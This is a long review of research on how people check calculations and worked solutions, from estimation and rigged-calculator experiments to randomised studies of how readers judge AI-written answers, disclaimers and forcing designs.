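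Forty-three students mentioned checking their work before deciding. One, however, planned to "change my work to match the calculator answer", which would lose the benefit of solving the problem independently. The question didn't include a specific problem or indicate whether the student was in an exam, and students might act differently in a real case. Calculators rarely get arithmetic wrong, so trusting one is more reasonable than trusting a worked solution whose author may have misunderstood the problem.

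For an equation, the reader can substitute both answers and see that only 17 works, so she doesn't have to decide whom to trust. The tile problem needs a third method that avoids the disputed conversion. A rough estimate might be enough when the answers are as far apart as 600 and 50, but she can get an exact result by drawing a square foot. Four six-inch tiles fit inside it, so 200 tiles cover 50 square feet.

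## Rigged-calculator experiments and the teaching of estimation

A reader who can neither substitute an answer back nor solve the problem again may still know roughly how big the answer should be. In an estimate check, she works out a rough figure separately and compares it with the answer. For the tiled bathroom floor, she can reject an answer of 600 square feet without reading the steps or converting any units. Each six-inch tile is smaller than a square foot, so 200 of them must cover less than 200 square feet. If she knows that 600 square feet is the size of a small flat, she doesn't even need to think about the tiles.

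### How wrong an answer has to be

An estimate can reliably reveal only errors that are large compared with its uncertainty. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 100 and the reader's estimates are always within 20% of the truth. If she estimates 100, she knows that the right answer lies between about 83 and 125. A solution that gives 115 is 15% too high, but it falls inside her range, so she cannot rule it out. She could do so only if her estimate were below 92. She is certain to catch a wrong answer, whatever her estimate, only if that answer is above 150 or below about 67.

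More generally, if her estimates are always within a factor of k of the right answer, she is certain to catch any answer that is wrong by more than a factor of k². Her estimate could be k times too big, and she would have to accept answers up to k times her estimate, which is k² times the right answer. The 600 square feet in the tile solution is 12 times too big, so anyone whose estimates are good to within a factor of three would catch it, but they would probably accept 58 square feet, which is also wrong.

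A novice can sometimes check an answer better by finding limits than by making a single estimate. *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation* (Craghead, 1991) describes how to do this for multiplication. To find limits for 465 × 87, she rounds both numbers down to get 400 × 80 = 32,000, then rounds both up to get 500 × 90 = 45,000. The rounding guarantees that the exact answer, 40,455, lies between these limits, so she doesn't have to judge how good her estimate is. An answer 15% too high would be about 46,500, which is over the upper limit and therefore certainly wrong. An answer 15% too low would be about 34,400, which is within the limits, so the check would miss it.

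Many everyday slips are either obvious when checked against a rough estimate or too small for the estimate to reveal. The Open University recommends a rough check for every sum done on a calculator, and gives the example of 3.421 + 5.986 + 12.00987. Rounding gives 3 + 6 + 12 = 21, and the calculator gives 21.41687. Someone who leaves out the first decimal point gets 3,438.99587 and should be suspicious. But someone who types 3.241 instead of 3.421 gets 21.23687, which also fits the estimate.

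### A calculator that gave false answers

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested whether students notice wrong answers when they have no reason to expect any. They programmed an on-screen calculator to show false answers to certain problems and gave it to undergraduates, who believed they were trying out a tutoring program. Because nobody told the students to estimate, the experiments measure how often people notice an implausible answer unprompted, not how many errors they would catch if they did estimate.

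The first study had 240 participants at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Half used a normal calculator, and half used one that added 15% to two of six answers, giving 60 instead of 52 for 1,994 − 1,942 and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 ÷ 12. The researchers counted a student as suspicious of the calculator if, after seeing a false answer, she either gave the right answer or typed the calculation again.

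Few students who used the rigged calculator showed suspicion: 20 of 94 (21%) on the subtraction and 8 of 109 (7%) on the division. Students with the normal calculator almost never retyped these two problems, so the few reactions weren't just a habit of double-checking. When the program invited feedback at the end, only 4 of the 120 students who had seen false answers mentioned any doubt about the calculator. Others may have had doubts and kept quiet, as did some of the children who read paragraphs containing a sentence that didn't belong.

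A rough estimate might well have missed errors of 15%, but stricter checks could have caught them. Sixty years after 1942 is 2002, so 1994 − 1942 must be less than 60. The answer must also end in 2, because 4 − 2 is 2. For the division, 7,200 ÷ 12 is 600, so 6,766 ÷ 12 must be less than 600.

LaCour and colleagues expected two changes to make students more suspicious. Some students had to wait four seconds for each answer, which might have encouraged them to estimate it. Some were given word problems. For example, the subtraction became a question about the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and the division became a question about tuition per credit hour. Neither change had a significant effect. Students who scored higher on a test of numeracy (general understanding of numbers) were more likely to become suspicious.

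The researchers then looked for an error big enough to notice. In pilot trials with 61 people, adding 30%, 60% or 90% to the answers did little to raise suspicion, so for the second study they added 120%, which made the grandmother's age 114. They also added two problems with answers that broke a basic rule. The calculator gave −63 for −9 × −7, which should be positive, and 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, although half of a number smaller than 1 can't be bigger than 1. They dropped the delay and recruited 120 undergraduates at Texas Tech University. A third study repeated the second with 122 students and offered $5 gift cards to twelve people drawn at random from the top 15% of performers.

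| Calculator users who showed suspicion | Study 1 (15% added) | Study 2 (120% added) | Study 3 (120% added, prize draw) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 21% | 61% | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7, wrong sign | – | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9, answer above 1 | – | 26% | 38% |

(The percentages printed for the first two problems in Study 3 don't match the paper's own counts, so the table uses the counts.)

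Most students accepted the answer to the division even when it was more than double the correct value. The table leaves out students who didn't type the whole problem into the calculator, some of whom probably worked out the answer in their heads. In Study 2, this excludes 48 of the 120 students from the figures for −9 × −7. The share of all students who would have noticed a false answer could therefore be higher than the table shows.

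Wording the problems concretely made a large difference in the second and third studies, raising the odds of suspicion about eightfold in Study 2. It made no difference in Study 1, probably because 60 is an ordinary age for a grandmother, whereas 114 is not. Comparing the studies, LaCour and colleagues found that bigger errors had raised suspicion mainly among students who saw the problems in words. A concrete setting seems to help when the wrong answer clashes with something the reader already knows. By the same reasoning, someone who reads that a bathroom has an area of 600 square feet is more likely to object than someone who reads only that 7,200 square inches make 600 square feet.

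The prize, a small chance of a $5 gift card, had less effect. Students in Study 3 averaged 16.6 out of 28 on the numeracy questions, compared with 14.4 in the first two studies, so they were probably trying harder. But they weren't significantly more suspicious overall, and suspicion rose on two problems and fell on the other two. A larger reward might still work, because this one was weak and the researchers compared separate studies instead of randomly offering the prize to some students.

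Students with higher numeracy were more suspicious in all three studies. Numeracy didn't predict whether students used the calculator, and most used it even for −9 × −7. Students who became suspicious of a false answer kept using the calculator about as often as everyone else.

### When good estimators check against a calculator

LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never made a rough estimate before calculating. An obvious remedy is to ask for the estimate first. The closest thing to a test of this is a 1980 experiment by Reys, Bestgen, Rybolt and Wyatt, which Craghead describes. They asked students and adults who were good at estimating to check their estimates on a calculator rigged to give wrong answers. The participants had what they needed to catch the errors, a sound estimate and a figure that didn't match it, but they usually accepted the calculator's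 answer and assumed that they had estimated badly.

Craghead gives no counts for this experiment and doesn't say how far off the false answers were, which matters because deferring to the calculator is reasonable if the disagreement is within the estimate's margin of error. But an estimator who knows she is always within 20% has no reason to accept an answer three times as big as hers. She can use estimation properly as a check only if she knows how accurate her estimates are and is willing to act on that knowledge.

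LaCour and colleagues name two later works that used rigged calculators to study how far highly numerate people defer to calculators. One is Glasgow and Reys (1998), *The authority of the calculator in the minds of college students*. The other is Reys (1984), a project report in *Developing Computational Estimation Materials for the Middle Grades*. The project's main purpose was to create and evaluate estimation lessons for pupils in grades 6 to 8.

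Some calculators now force the user to estimate first. UC San Diego describes one called QAMA, which shows the result only after the user enters a reasonable estimate. Berry and Malcolm (2012) presented a similar application for schoolchildren, the Estimation Calculator. The dissertation *Feedback in Software and a Desktop Manufacturing Context for Learning Estimation Strategies* reports four studies in which pupils used it and immediately saw the percentage error of each estimate.

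Estimating before seeing the answer helps avoid anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. A reader who has already seen 600, for example, may find 500 a natural guess. But these calculators can check an estimate only by comparing it with the right answer. They are useful for practising estimation, and with enough practice a pupil might learn how far to trust her own figures, but using one doesn't test whether she would catch a wrong answer.

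To find that out, researchers would need to ask some readers but not others for an estimate before showing them a mix of right and wrong answers. The wrong answers would have to range from slightly off to absurd. Otherwise the choice of errors alone could make estimation look useless or excellent, much as the calculator results rose from 21% to 61% on the same subtraction.

### Units, signs and extreme cases

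Other checks also test whether an answer is reasonable without following the whole solution. A problem in *Number Sense and Nonsense*, by Markovits, Hershkowitz and Bruckheimer, shows how these checks differ. A bath has two outlets, one that empties it in 10 minutes on its own and another that empties it in 4. The task is to find how long the bath takes to empty with both open.

The right answer is 40/14, or a little under 3 minutes. Markovits and colleagues found that many sixth and seventh graders simply did something to the two numbers, such as adding them, multiplying them or taking the average. A reader could test the results in three ways:

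- **Units.** Multiplying minutes by minutes gives square minutes, which can't be a time.
- **An extreme case.** If the second outlet were nearly blocked and took 1,000 minutes alone, the bath would empty in just under 10 minutes. A method that gives something very different is wrong.
- **Limits.** The faster outlet needs 4 minutes alone, so both together must take less. Two outlets as fast as that one would take 2 minutes, so these two must take more.

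| Method | Answer | Units | Result when one outlet takes 1,000 minutes | Between 2 and 4 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 40 | Wrong | 10,000, wrong | No |
| Add | 14 | Right | 1,010, wrong | No |
| Average | 7 | Right | 505, wrong | No |
| Subtract | 6 | Right | 990, wrong | No |
| Take the faster outlet's time | 4 | Right | 10, nearly right | No |

The limits expose every answer in the table, but they would miss an arithmetic slip that gave 3.5 minutes. The extreme case wouldn't catch that slip either, because it tests the method and not the final number. But it also works when the answer is a formula and the reader has no number to compare with an estimate.

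A unit check can be more useful than any estimate in the tile problem because it can show where the error is. Step 3 divides 7,200 square inches by 12 inches per foot. One of the inches cancels, leaving 600 inches times feet rather than square feet. Dividing by 12 again turns the remaining inches into feet and gives the right answer, 50. This works only if the reader writes the 12 as "inches per foot." If she mistakenly writes "12 square inches per square foot," the units come out right and the check misses the error. The check also can't detect a missing number that has no units, such as the half in the formula for the area of a triangle.

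Sign checks are easiest when the problem's setting determines the sign. An age or a length, for example, can't be negative. When only the rules of algebra determine the sign, the reader has to know them. LaCour and colleagues asked their students to simplify −5.25². By convention the minus sign applies after the squaring, so the answer is negative, but only 7 of the 120 students in Study 2 got it right. Most of them multiplied 5.25 by itself and gave a positive answer, apparently thinking that two minus signs would cancel. Someone who believes this would reject a correct solution because of its sign.

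An order-of-magnitude check tests only whether an answer is about ten, a hundred or a thousand times too big or too small. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value* gives the example of a traveller in Toronto offered a two-and-a-half-hour flight to Sydney. Australia is more than 10,000 km away and airliners fly at less than 1,000 km/h, so the flight should take at least ten hours. The ticket must be for Sydney, Nova Scotia. The guide also warns that a plausible result isn't necessarily correct and that expecting a particular result can bias people who then look for it.

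Extreme-case checks are common in physics, where answers are often formulas, but in the exams described earlier, fewer than half of the students who tried to check their answer at large distances did so properly. Those exams don't show whether teaching novices the same checks would help them reject someone else's wrong solution.

### A short teaching unit on reasonable answers

Markovits and colleagues tried to teach students to judge whether answers made sense. They first gave sixth and seventh graders problems that needed little or no calculation. About a third of the students said that a boy who is 1.5 metres tall at the age of ten will be 3 metres tall at twenty. When asked to place the decimal point in the digits 176, the result of 5.5 × 3.2, students counted decimal places, as they had learned to do, and wrote 1.76. This gave the wrong answer because the final zero of 17.60 had been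 dropped. They could have seen that the answer is 17.6 by noticing that 5 × 3 is 15.

The students often had the knowledge they needed. When the researchers asked them directly whether a man can be three metres tall, they said definitely not. But they didn't apply what they knew to the result of a calculation, because they assumed that a standard method must give the right answer.

The researchers then taught a short unit of activities on estimation and reasonable results. They report large improvements on questions like these:

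| Question | Without the unit | After the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a reasonable time for the bath or a similar problem | 36% | 85% |
| Gave a fraction of a book when sharing 188 books among 6 libraries | 34% | 3% |

(The 36% generously counts "about half a minute" as reasonable for the bath, although the limits above rule it out.)

These changes are much bigger than those most of the alerts and checklists produced, and they fit the idea that students had common sense about quantities but needed a push to use it. A reminder can provide that push with little effort. But Markovits and colleagues describe no control group, and the students may have learned to recognise a type of question. A student who has just been taught that nobody can receive a third of a book will round the next answer about books, but may not think harder about anything else. The students were also giving their own answers,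 so the results don't show whether they would have caught an unreasonable answer in someone else's solution.

The unit was less effective at teaching facts that students didn't know. Only 29% of those who hadn't taken it gave a reasonable speed for a plane flying from London to New York, even though the researchers accepted anything from 500 to 1,500 km/h. Some students estimated that a car was wider than a road. Correct responses to questions about everyday measurements roughly doubled after the teaching, but Markovits and colleagues thought this kind of knowledge probably takes years of schooling to develop. Being told to check wouldn't help the traveller in Toronto if she didn't know how fast planes fly.

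### Why weak estimators gain least

The estimate check helps poor estimators least, although they most need a quick way to catch errors. If a reader's estimates can be four times too big or too small, she is certain to catch only answers that are wrong by more than a factor of 16. She might even accept the answer of 600 square feet. If she also overrates her accuracy, she will object to correct answers that differ from her estimates.

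*Solving Math Problems Approximately* notes that children and many adults are poor at estimating. In *Computational Estimation Skill of College Students*, Hanson and Hogan (2000) gave 77 students only a short time to estimate each answer. The students did well on most problems that involved adding or subtracting whole numbers, but poorly on multiplying and dividing decimals and on subtracting fractions. They were also better at working out exact answers than at estimating them, so for these students estimation is a separate skill to learn and is harder than the calculation it is supposed to check.

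Craghead cites similar results from national tests. Only 24% of 13-year-olds picked the right estimate for 12/13 + 7/8 from a list, although each fraction is close to 1, so the sum is close to 2. Craghead also cites several studies in which students asked to estimate worked out the exact answer and rounded it. An estimate made this way repeats any mistake in the student's method, just as solving the problem again can.

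Mistaken beliefs about numbers can also lead students who use this check to reject correct solutions. Markovits and colleagues asked 328 students whether 426.5 ÷ 0.469 is less than, equal to or greater than 426.5. It is greater, about 909, because dividing by a number between 0 and 1 makes the result bigger, but only 40% of the students answered correctly. Most of the others explained that a number becomes smaller when you divide it. A student who believes that would reject 909 as unreasonable and might accept 200, the result of multiplying instead.

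## Randomised studies with AI-written answers

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged their own work or other people's. An AI's answer may be harder to check because it is usually tidy and confidently worded, even when it is wrong. In several randomised experiments, participants judged AI answers, or answers presented as an AI's, and researchers counted how many wrong ones the participants accepted. The researchers varied the layout of the steps, the practice participants had beforehand, the warnings attached to the answer, or when the answer appeared.

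### Changing the layout of the steps

Zhou and colleagues compared different ways of laying out the steps in a solution. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and analysed results from 125, excluding four whose average time per solution was under 20 seconds or over 400. Each student judged nine wrong solutions and one correct one. The students knew they were looking for errors, because they had to mark each solution correct or incorrect and name any faulty step.

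The researchers randomly gave each student one of four layouts. The first was ordinary text. The second showed the text one step at a time, with forward and back buttons. The third turned each step into a line of simple computer code, next to a list of the current value of every quantity. The fourth was a diagram that showed the quantities as boxes and the operations as lines joining them. The three interactive layouts also kept the problem in view beside the solution, summarised its numbers, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared.

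| Layout | Right verdict | Named the faulty step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive layouts did significantly better than ordinary text on verdicts and on locating the error, and they didn't differ significantly from one another. The time savings are less certain, since no two layouts differed significantly in speed. (Zhou and colleagues print the same test statistic for verdicts, locations and times, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of them.)

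The diagram probably helped students see the errors better, rather than just making them object more. Because so many of the solutions were wrong, objecting more often could have raised verdict scores on its own, but students would still have had to guess which step was wrong. The diagram raised scores for locating the error by 19 percentage points and verdict scores by 12.

Most of the layout features do something that a careful reader could do for herself:

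- Keeping the problem in view saves her from having to remember to go back and reread it.
- The coloured quantities let her follow one number from line to line, much like saying what each number measures.
- The buttons make her take one step at a time, as the guided checklist did for programmers.
- The lines in the diagram show which earlier values a step uses, so she doesn't have to look back for them as mathematicians do.

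Readers could copy out the given numbers and draw the lines by hand, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether this works as well as the layouts. Each layout combined several features, so the results don't show which features helped.

The students were also not novices in this subject. They had all taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school, and the problems came from a collection meant for younger pupils. When they missed an error, they had probably lost track of the steps, which a clearer layout can fix. The diagram for the tile problem would join 7,200 to 600 with a line for the division by 12, which wouldn't help a reader who doesn't know about square feet.

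### Practice in judging AI drafts

Practice might help a reader with any answer, whereas a layout helps only while she is using it. Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, tested this over several weeks at a Chinese university. They randomly assigned 744 third-year students to four ways of writing reports, and 639 of them completed the final test. Each student wrote four reports of 2,500 to 3,000 words. In the test, everyone looked for problems in the same AI-written report without using AI. The report was about 1,200 words long and contained 12 planted errors.

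| How students wrote the four reports | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| AI drafted; the student evaluated and revised | 61.2% |
| The student drafted; AI evaluated; the student revised | 52.5% |
| The student drafted; AI revised; the student accepted or rejected each change | 50.8% |
| No AI | 51.1% |

Students who had practised evaluating AI drafts caught about 7.3 of the 12 errors, roughly one more than students in the other groups. An error counted as caught only if the student explained what was wrong, so lucky guesses can't account for much of this result. Fan and Chang also adjusted for how many correct passages each student had marked as errors.

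The students who accepted or rejected an AI's changes had also spent four rounds judging its work. They later wrote better reports on their own than the group without AI (15.9 points out of 24 against 14.6) but caught no more errors. This may have been because the AI had already chosen which passages to change, so the students practised judging changes but not looking for errors. Fan and Chang point out that the students who evaluated whole drafts differed from this group in other ways too. For example, they saw more AI-written text and could go back over it.

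Some students who were supposed to evaluate the AI's draft asked the AI to do it. On average, 28% of this group's requests were for a judgement, such as what was wrong with a paragraph. Students who had said at the start that they tended to depend on AI made more of these requests. Across the whole experiment, students caught about 4 percentage points fewer errors for each additional point of self-reported dependence on a five-point scale. The students who ruled on the AI's changes couldn't ask the AI to judge for them, because they had to enter each decision and a reason in a form without access to the AI.

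Students' satisfaction with their own work was unrelated to how many errors they caught (a correlation of 0.015), so a student can't take feeling pleased with her work as a sign that she has checked it well. Fan and Chang didn't ask students how many errors they thought they had found, so the result doesn't show that they were unaware of missing some.

The test used a report, not a mathematical derivation. A third of the planted errors were citations that were invented or misrepresented their source, which have no counterpart in the tile solution. The rest were logical fallacies and conclusions that didn't match the evidence, which are closer to a step that doesn't follow from the previous ones. The advantage appeared for all three kinds of error and was largest for citations. Students took the test straight after the last round, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

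Shorter lessons about AI have produced mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that one such lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task, but it also cites a 2025 experiment titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*.

### Disclaimers and highlighted doubts

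Many chatbots already carry a disclaimer, which is a form of the "there may be errors" alert. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a disclaimer with two other ways of making people more careful. They recruited 400 American adults online, excluded three who failed attention checks, and gave everyone two difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People first answered alone, then answered again after seeing advice, half of it wrong, written by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024.

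One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their problem. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group read an argument that didn't name the answer it supported, so they had to work out which option it was.

The results below cover only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's:

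| Advice shown | Rejected wrong advice | Followed right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 66% |
| With a disclaimer | 56% | 71% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 52% |
| With the answer left implicit | 63% | 58% |

Highlighting helped people reject 18 percentage points more of the wrong advice, but they also followed 14 points less of the right advice. When the answer was left implicit, people rejected 19 points more of the wrong advice and followed 8 points less of the right advice. Both gains were statistically significant, while the losses could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer group did better on both kinds of advice, and it was also the only group with a significantly better balance between them.

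In signal detection terms, if rejecting wrong advice counts as a detection and rejecting right advice as a false alarm, d′ is about 0.3 for plain advice, 0.4 with highlighting, 0.5 with the answer left implicit and 0.7 with the disclaimer. Highlighting mostly made people more willing to reject any advice, whether right or wrong.

It is odd that the disclaimer had the best result, because it was identical for right and wrong advice and so couldn't help anyone identify which to reject. If it did improve people's judgement, it must have prompted them to check the reasoning. But chance could also plausibly explain the result, because the experiment used only two LSAT questions, Bo and colleagues made many comparisons, and the disclaimer's better balance was only just significant (p = 0.04).

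In the second half of the experiment, the same people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. None of the three methods, including the disclaimer, significantly improved the balance between following good advice and ignoring bad advice. When the AI left out the last calculation, people ignored 43% of the bad advice, compared with 15% for the plain version, but they followed only 67% of the good advice, compared with 91%. Any move towards the AI's figure counted as following its advice. Some people may have decided that finishing the calculation was not worth the effort.

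Highlighting words by their probability can miss errors in worked solutions, because a word's probability measures how expected it is after the words before it, not whether the claim is true. "There are 12 inches in a foot" is a very predictable sentence, so highlighting might well leave the tile error unmarked. A novice could then take the lack of highlighting as a reason to trust the step.

The wording of a disclaimer may matter. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a survey, found that people disliked vague statements such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred ones that told them what to do, such as "double-check for accuracy". Bo and colleagues used a reminder of the second kind. However, the survey did not measure how many errors people caught, and Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a disclaimer that never changes.

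### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Making people think before they can accept an answer is a stronger measure than a disclaimer. Doctors have long used diagnostic time-outs and checklists for this purpose, and psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to replace in three-quarters of the meals and suggested replacing a different one in the rest.

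The researchers analysed results from 199 participants. Some had no AI, while others immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation and sometimes a confidence level. In the remaining designs, which used forcing, people either decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| Picked the right ingredient to remove | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
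|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 56% | 8% |
| The same, with forcing | 57% | 27% |

(Each person used two of the designs, so these are averages from a statistical model.)

When the AI was wrong, people made the right choice more than three times as often with forcing, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The explanations apparently led few people to check the plate and see what the AI had missed.

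Across all the meals, the forcing designs made almost no difference. Since the AI's suggestion was right for three meals in four, people who used these designs must have done slightly worse on those meals. By a rough calculation from the figures, they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time on those meals, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. As in the LSAT results, they rejected more wrong advice but also used less right advice.

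Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among their three forcing designs, so their experiment doesn't show that answering first is the best of them. The LSAT experiment can't show this either, because every group answered first. Doing so may have protected them all to some extent, but people who then saw plain advice still switched to a wrong answer 56% of the time. Committing to an answer evidently doesn't make people stick to it, and on questions this hard they often had little reason to, since only 36% of first answers were right.

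Forcing doesn't always reduce reliance on wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, forcing helped both these people and those who do enjoy effortful thinking choose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong, but only the second group became significantly better at choosing the best replacement.

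*AI Watchdog* also describes an experiment in which people who saw part of an AI's solution relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. Showing the complete solution worked better still, which suggests that seeing all of an AI's steps can help readers.

### How AI answers go wrong

How much these results matter to a user depends on how often her AI is wrong and what kinds of mistakes it makes. Zhang and Graf (2025) studied both in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*. They wrote three types of problem that they expected to be hard for language models, ten of each, and had four models solve every problem three times.

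| Right answers (of 30) | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two five-digit numbers | 2 | 28 | 4 | 30 |
| Find two numbers from their sum and product | 25 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Find whole numbers that fit an equation such as 2x³ = 3y² | 8 | 21 | 20 | 25 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones are much better at mathematics, so the table is a poor guide to error rates today. It does show that a model's accuracy can vary widely between types of problem. DeepSeek-R1 solved every sum-and-product problem but failed at most of the multiplications, and a user who had seen only its sum-and-product answers would have had no reason to expect those failures.

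The researchers also had o1 label each step, and an expert checked a sample of its labels. Most of the errors were slips, such as adding partial products wrongly at the end of a long multiplication. Misunderstandings of the mathematics were rarer and appeared mainly in the equations. A novice can catch the slips with a calculator and check the equations by substituting the answer back, as Zhang and Graf did when they marked them. For example, x = 6 and y = 12 make both sides of 2x³ = 3y² equal 432.

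Some of the wrong answers followed steps labelled as having no clear error. A reader checking one of these solutions line by line might have accepted every line and the answer. Substitution or a second calculation would still have exposed the mistake.

Error rates can be far higher on other kinds of work. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) describes children who shared their screens with Google's Gemini while they wrote programs in Scratch, a language for beginners. In the classroom part of the study, Gemini missed the error in 371 (two-thirds) of the 555 coded cases where the children's work contained one. In another 48 cases, it reported an error that didn't exist. Following a child's work on a shared screen is a different task from solving a typed problem, so these figures shouldn't be applied to worked solutions. They do give reason for caution about having an AI check one's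 own working in this way.

On everyday questions the AI may be right much more often than in the experiments. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 attempts at quiz problems by students who were using ChatGPT. Students got the problem wrong after following a wrong suggestion in 13 attempts, and after ignoring a correct one in 46. The study was observational, and the balance between these mistakes would change with harder questions. But because these students more often went wrong by rejecting good advice, a measure that made them more suspicious of the AI could have led them to reject even more of it.

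### When errors are rare and fluent

The LSAT results show how much the share of wrong advice matters. Suppose people keep rejecting wrong advice and following correct advice at the rates Bo and colleagues found, and only that share changes. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions about whether to follow the AI, again counting only cases where its answer differs from the person's own.

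| Share of advice that is wrong | Plain | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 63.5% | 57.0% | 60.5% |
| 10% | 63.8% | 69.5% | 53.0% | 58.5% |

When half of the advice is wrong, all three methods beat plain advice. When a tenth of it is wrong, highlighting and the implicit answer do more harm than good. Highlighting is worthwhile only when more than about 44% of the advice is wrong, and the implicit answer only when more than about 30% is. These figures treat the uncertain losses on correct advice as real. People might also become less watchful when errors are rare, as they do in visual search.

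A similar calculation isn't possible for the interactive layouts, because students judged only about 31 correct solutions in each. If a layout had doubled the false alarm rate from 10% to 20%, about three more students would have objected to correct work, too few to distinguish from chance. But for someone whose AI is right 95 times in 100, that increase would add nine or ten false alarms per 100 solutions, while helping them catch at most five errors.

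The researchers also partly chose how hard the errors were to catch. Fan and Chang first tested the errors on a small group and planned to rewrite any type that more than 90% or fewer than 10% of readers caught. That was sensible, because very easy or very hard errors can't show a difference between groups, but the 61% detection rate therefore partly reflects their choice of difficulty. Their finding that practice helped is more informative than the rate.

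Planted errors may also be easier to notice than errors an AI makes on its own. Zhou and colleagues made each wrong solution by altering a single step, which might clash with the sound reasoning around it. A model that misreads the problem at the start can produce a solution in which every later step is consistent with the misreading. Good writing makes such an error even harder to suspect. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people's judgments of AI answers depended strongly on how fluent the answers seemed and how they used citations, both of which can hide factual mistakes.

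Suppose an AI misread the bathroom as 10 tiles wide and 20 *feet* long. It could convert the width to 5 feet, multiply by 20, and get 100 square feet, a believable size for a large bathroom. The units would be right and each line would follow from the one before. A reader would have to go back to the question to find the mistake.

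## What checking costs an ordinary user of AI

A check that can expose an error may still not be worth the time. Someone who asks an AI a dozen questions a day won't solve each one again by hand, and she would gain little from doing so if most of the answers are right. The table compares what each strategy requires of the user with the errors it can expose. "M" marks entries based on a measurement, often from a different task, and "I" marks inferences.

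| Strategy | Time | Knowledge needed | Can expose | Can't expose | Works without reading the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read with a warning in mind | About 1 min for a short solution (M) | Enough to judge each step (I) | Clashes between nearby lines (M) | Wrong rules that the reader believes (I) | No (I) |
| Explain each step | Several minutes (I) | The reason for each step (I) | Steps with no reason behind them (I) | Steps with a plausible false reason (I) | No (I) |
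| Guided checklist | 11 min extra on a short code change (M) | What each item means (M) | Problems on the list (M) | Problems missing from the list (M) | No (I) |
| Substitute the answer back | Under 1 min for a simple equation (I) | Arithmetic (I) | Wrong values (I) | Missing solutions, bad reasoning (I) | Yes (I) |
| Solve the problem again | As long as solving it takes (I) | Enough to solve it (M) | Errors that change the answer (I) | Mistakes that the reader shares (I) | Yes (I) |
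| Estimate | Under 1 min (I) | A feel for numbers and sizes (M) | Large errors (M) | Small errors (M) | Yes (I) |
| Ask another AI | About 1 min (I) | Little, unless the AIs disagree (I) | Some faulty steps (M) | Mistakes that both AIs make (I) | Yes (I) |

Most of these times are inferred because few researchers have timed the checks. The one-minute figure comes from Zhou and colleagues, who used time as a measure of effort. It is a rough measure, since a reader who gives up early also finishes quickly.

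Looking things up probably takes longer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a web search. Sessions averaged about 20 minutes, including a tutorial and several questionnaires, so people can't have spent much more than three minutes per question on average, including any checking.

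In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. On average, respondents were close to neutral on whether fact-checking AI answers takes too much time (2.92 on a five-point agreement scale). That may be because people choose quick checks or skip slow ones. One person the researchers interviewed said she would probably not open a source if she was in a rush.

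### How often people check, and by what means

In the same survey of 1,000 people, 94.7% said they checked AI answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did and 1.4% said they always did. They most often looked for more information online, reviewed the AI's sources, or read what other people online had written. They seldom compared several chatbots or asked the AI how confident it was. The questionnaire listed seven ways of checking but left out redoing a calculation, substituting an answer back and following the steps, so people who checked in those ways could not report it.

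Other surveys give very different figures. National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, a press release, reports that 17.4% always verify, twelve times the share that Warren and colleagues found. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 51.6% of participants said that they always verify numbers. The samples and the questions both differed. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each particular step. Participants in *Verification Without Distrust* picked from a list the kinds of output that they always verify, which is easier than remembering how often they have looked something up.

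The most relevant survey for worked solutions comes from an engineering course at Boston University. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026) asked students at the start and end of a semester what, if anything, they did to check whether an AI's response was correct. Students answered in their own words and could mention several methods.

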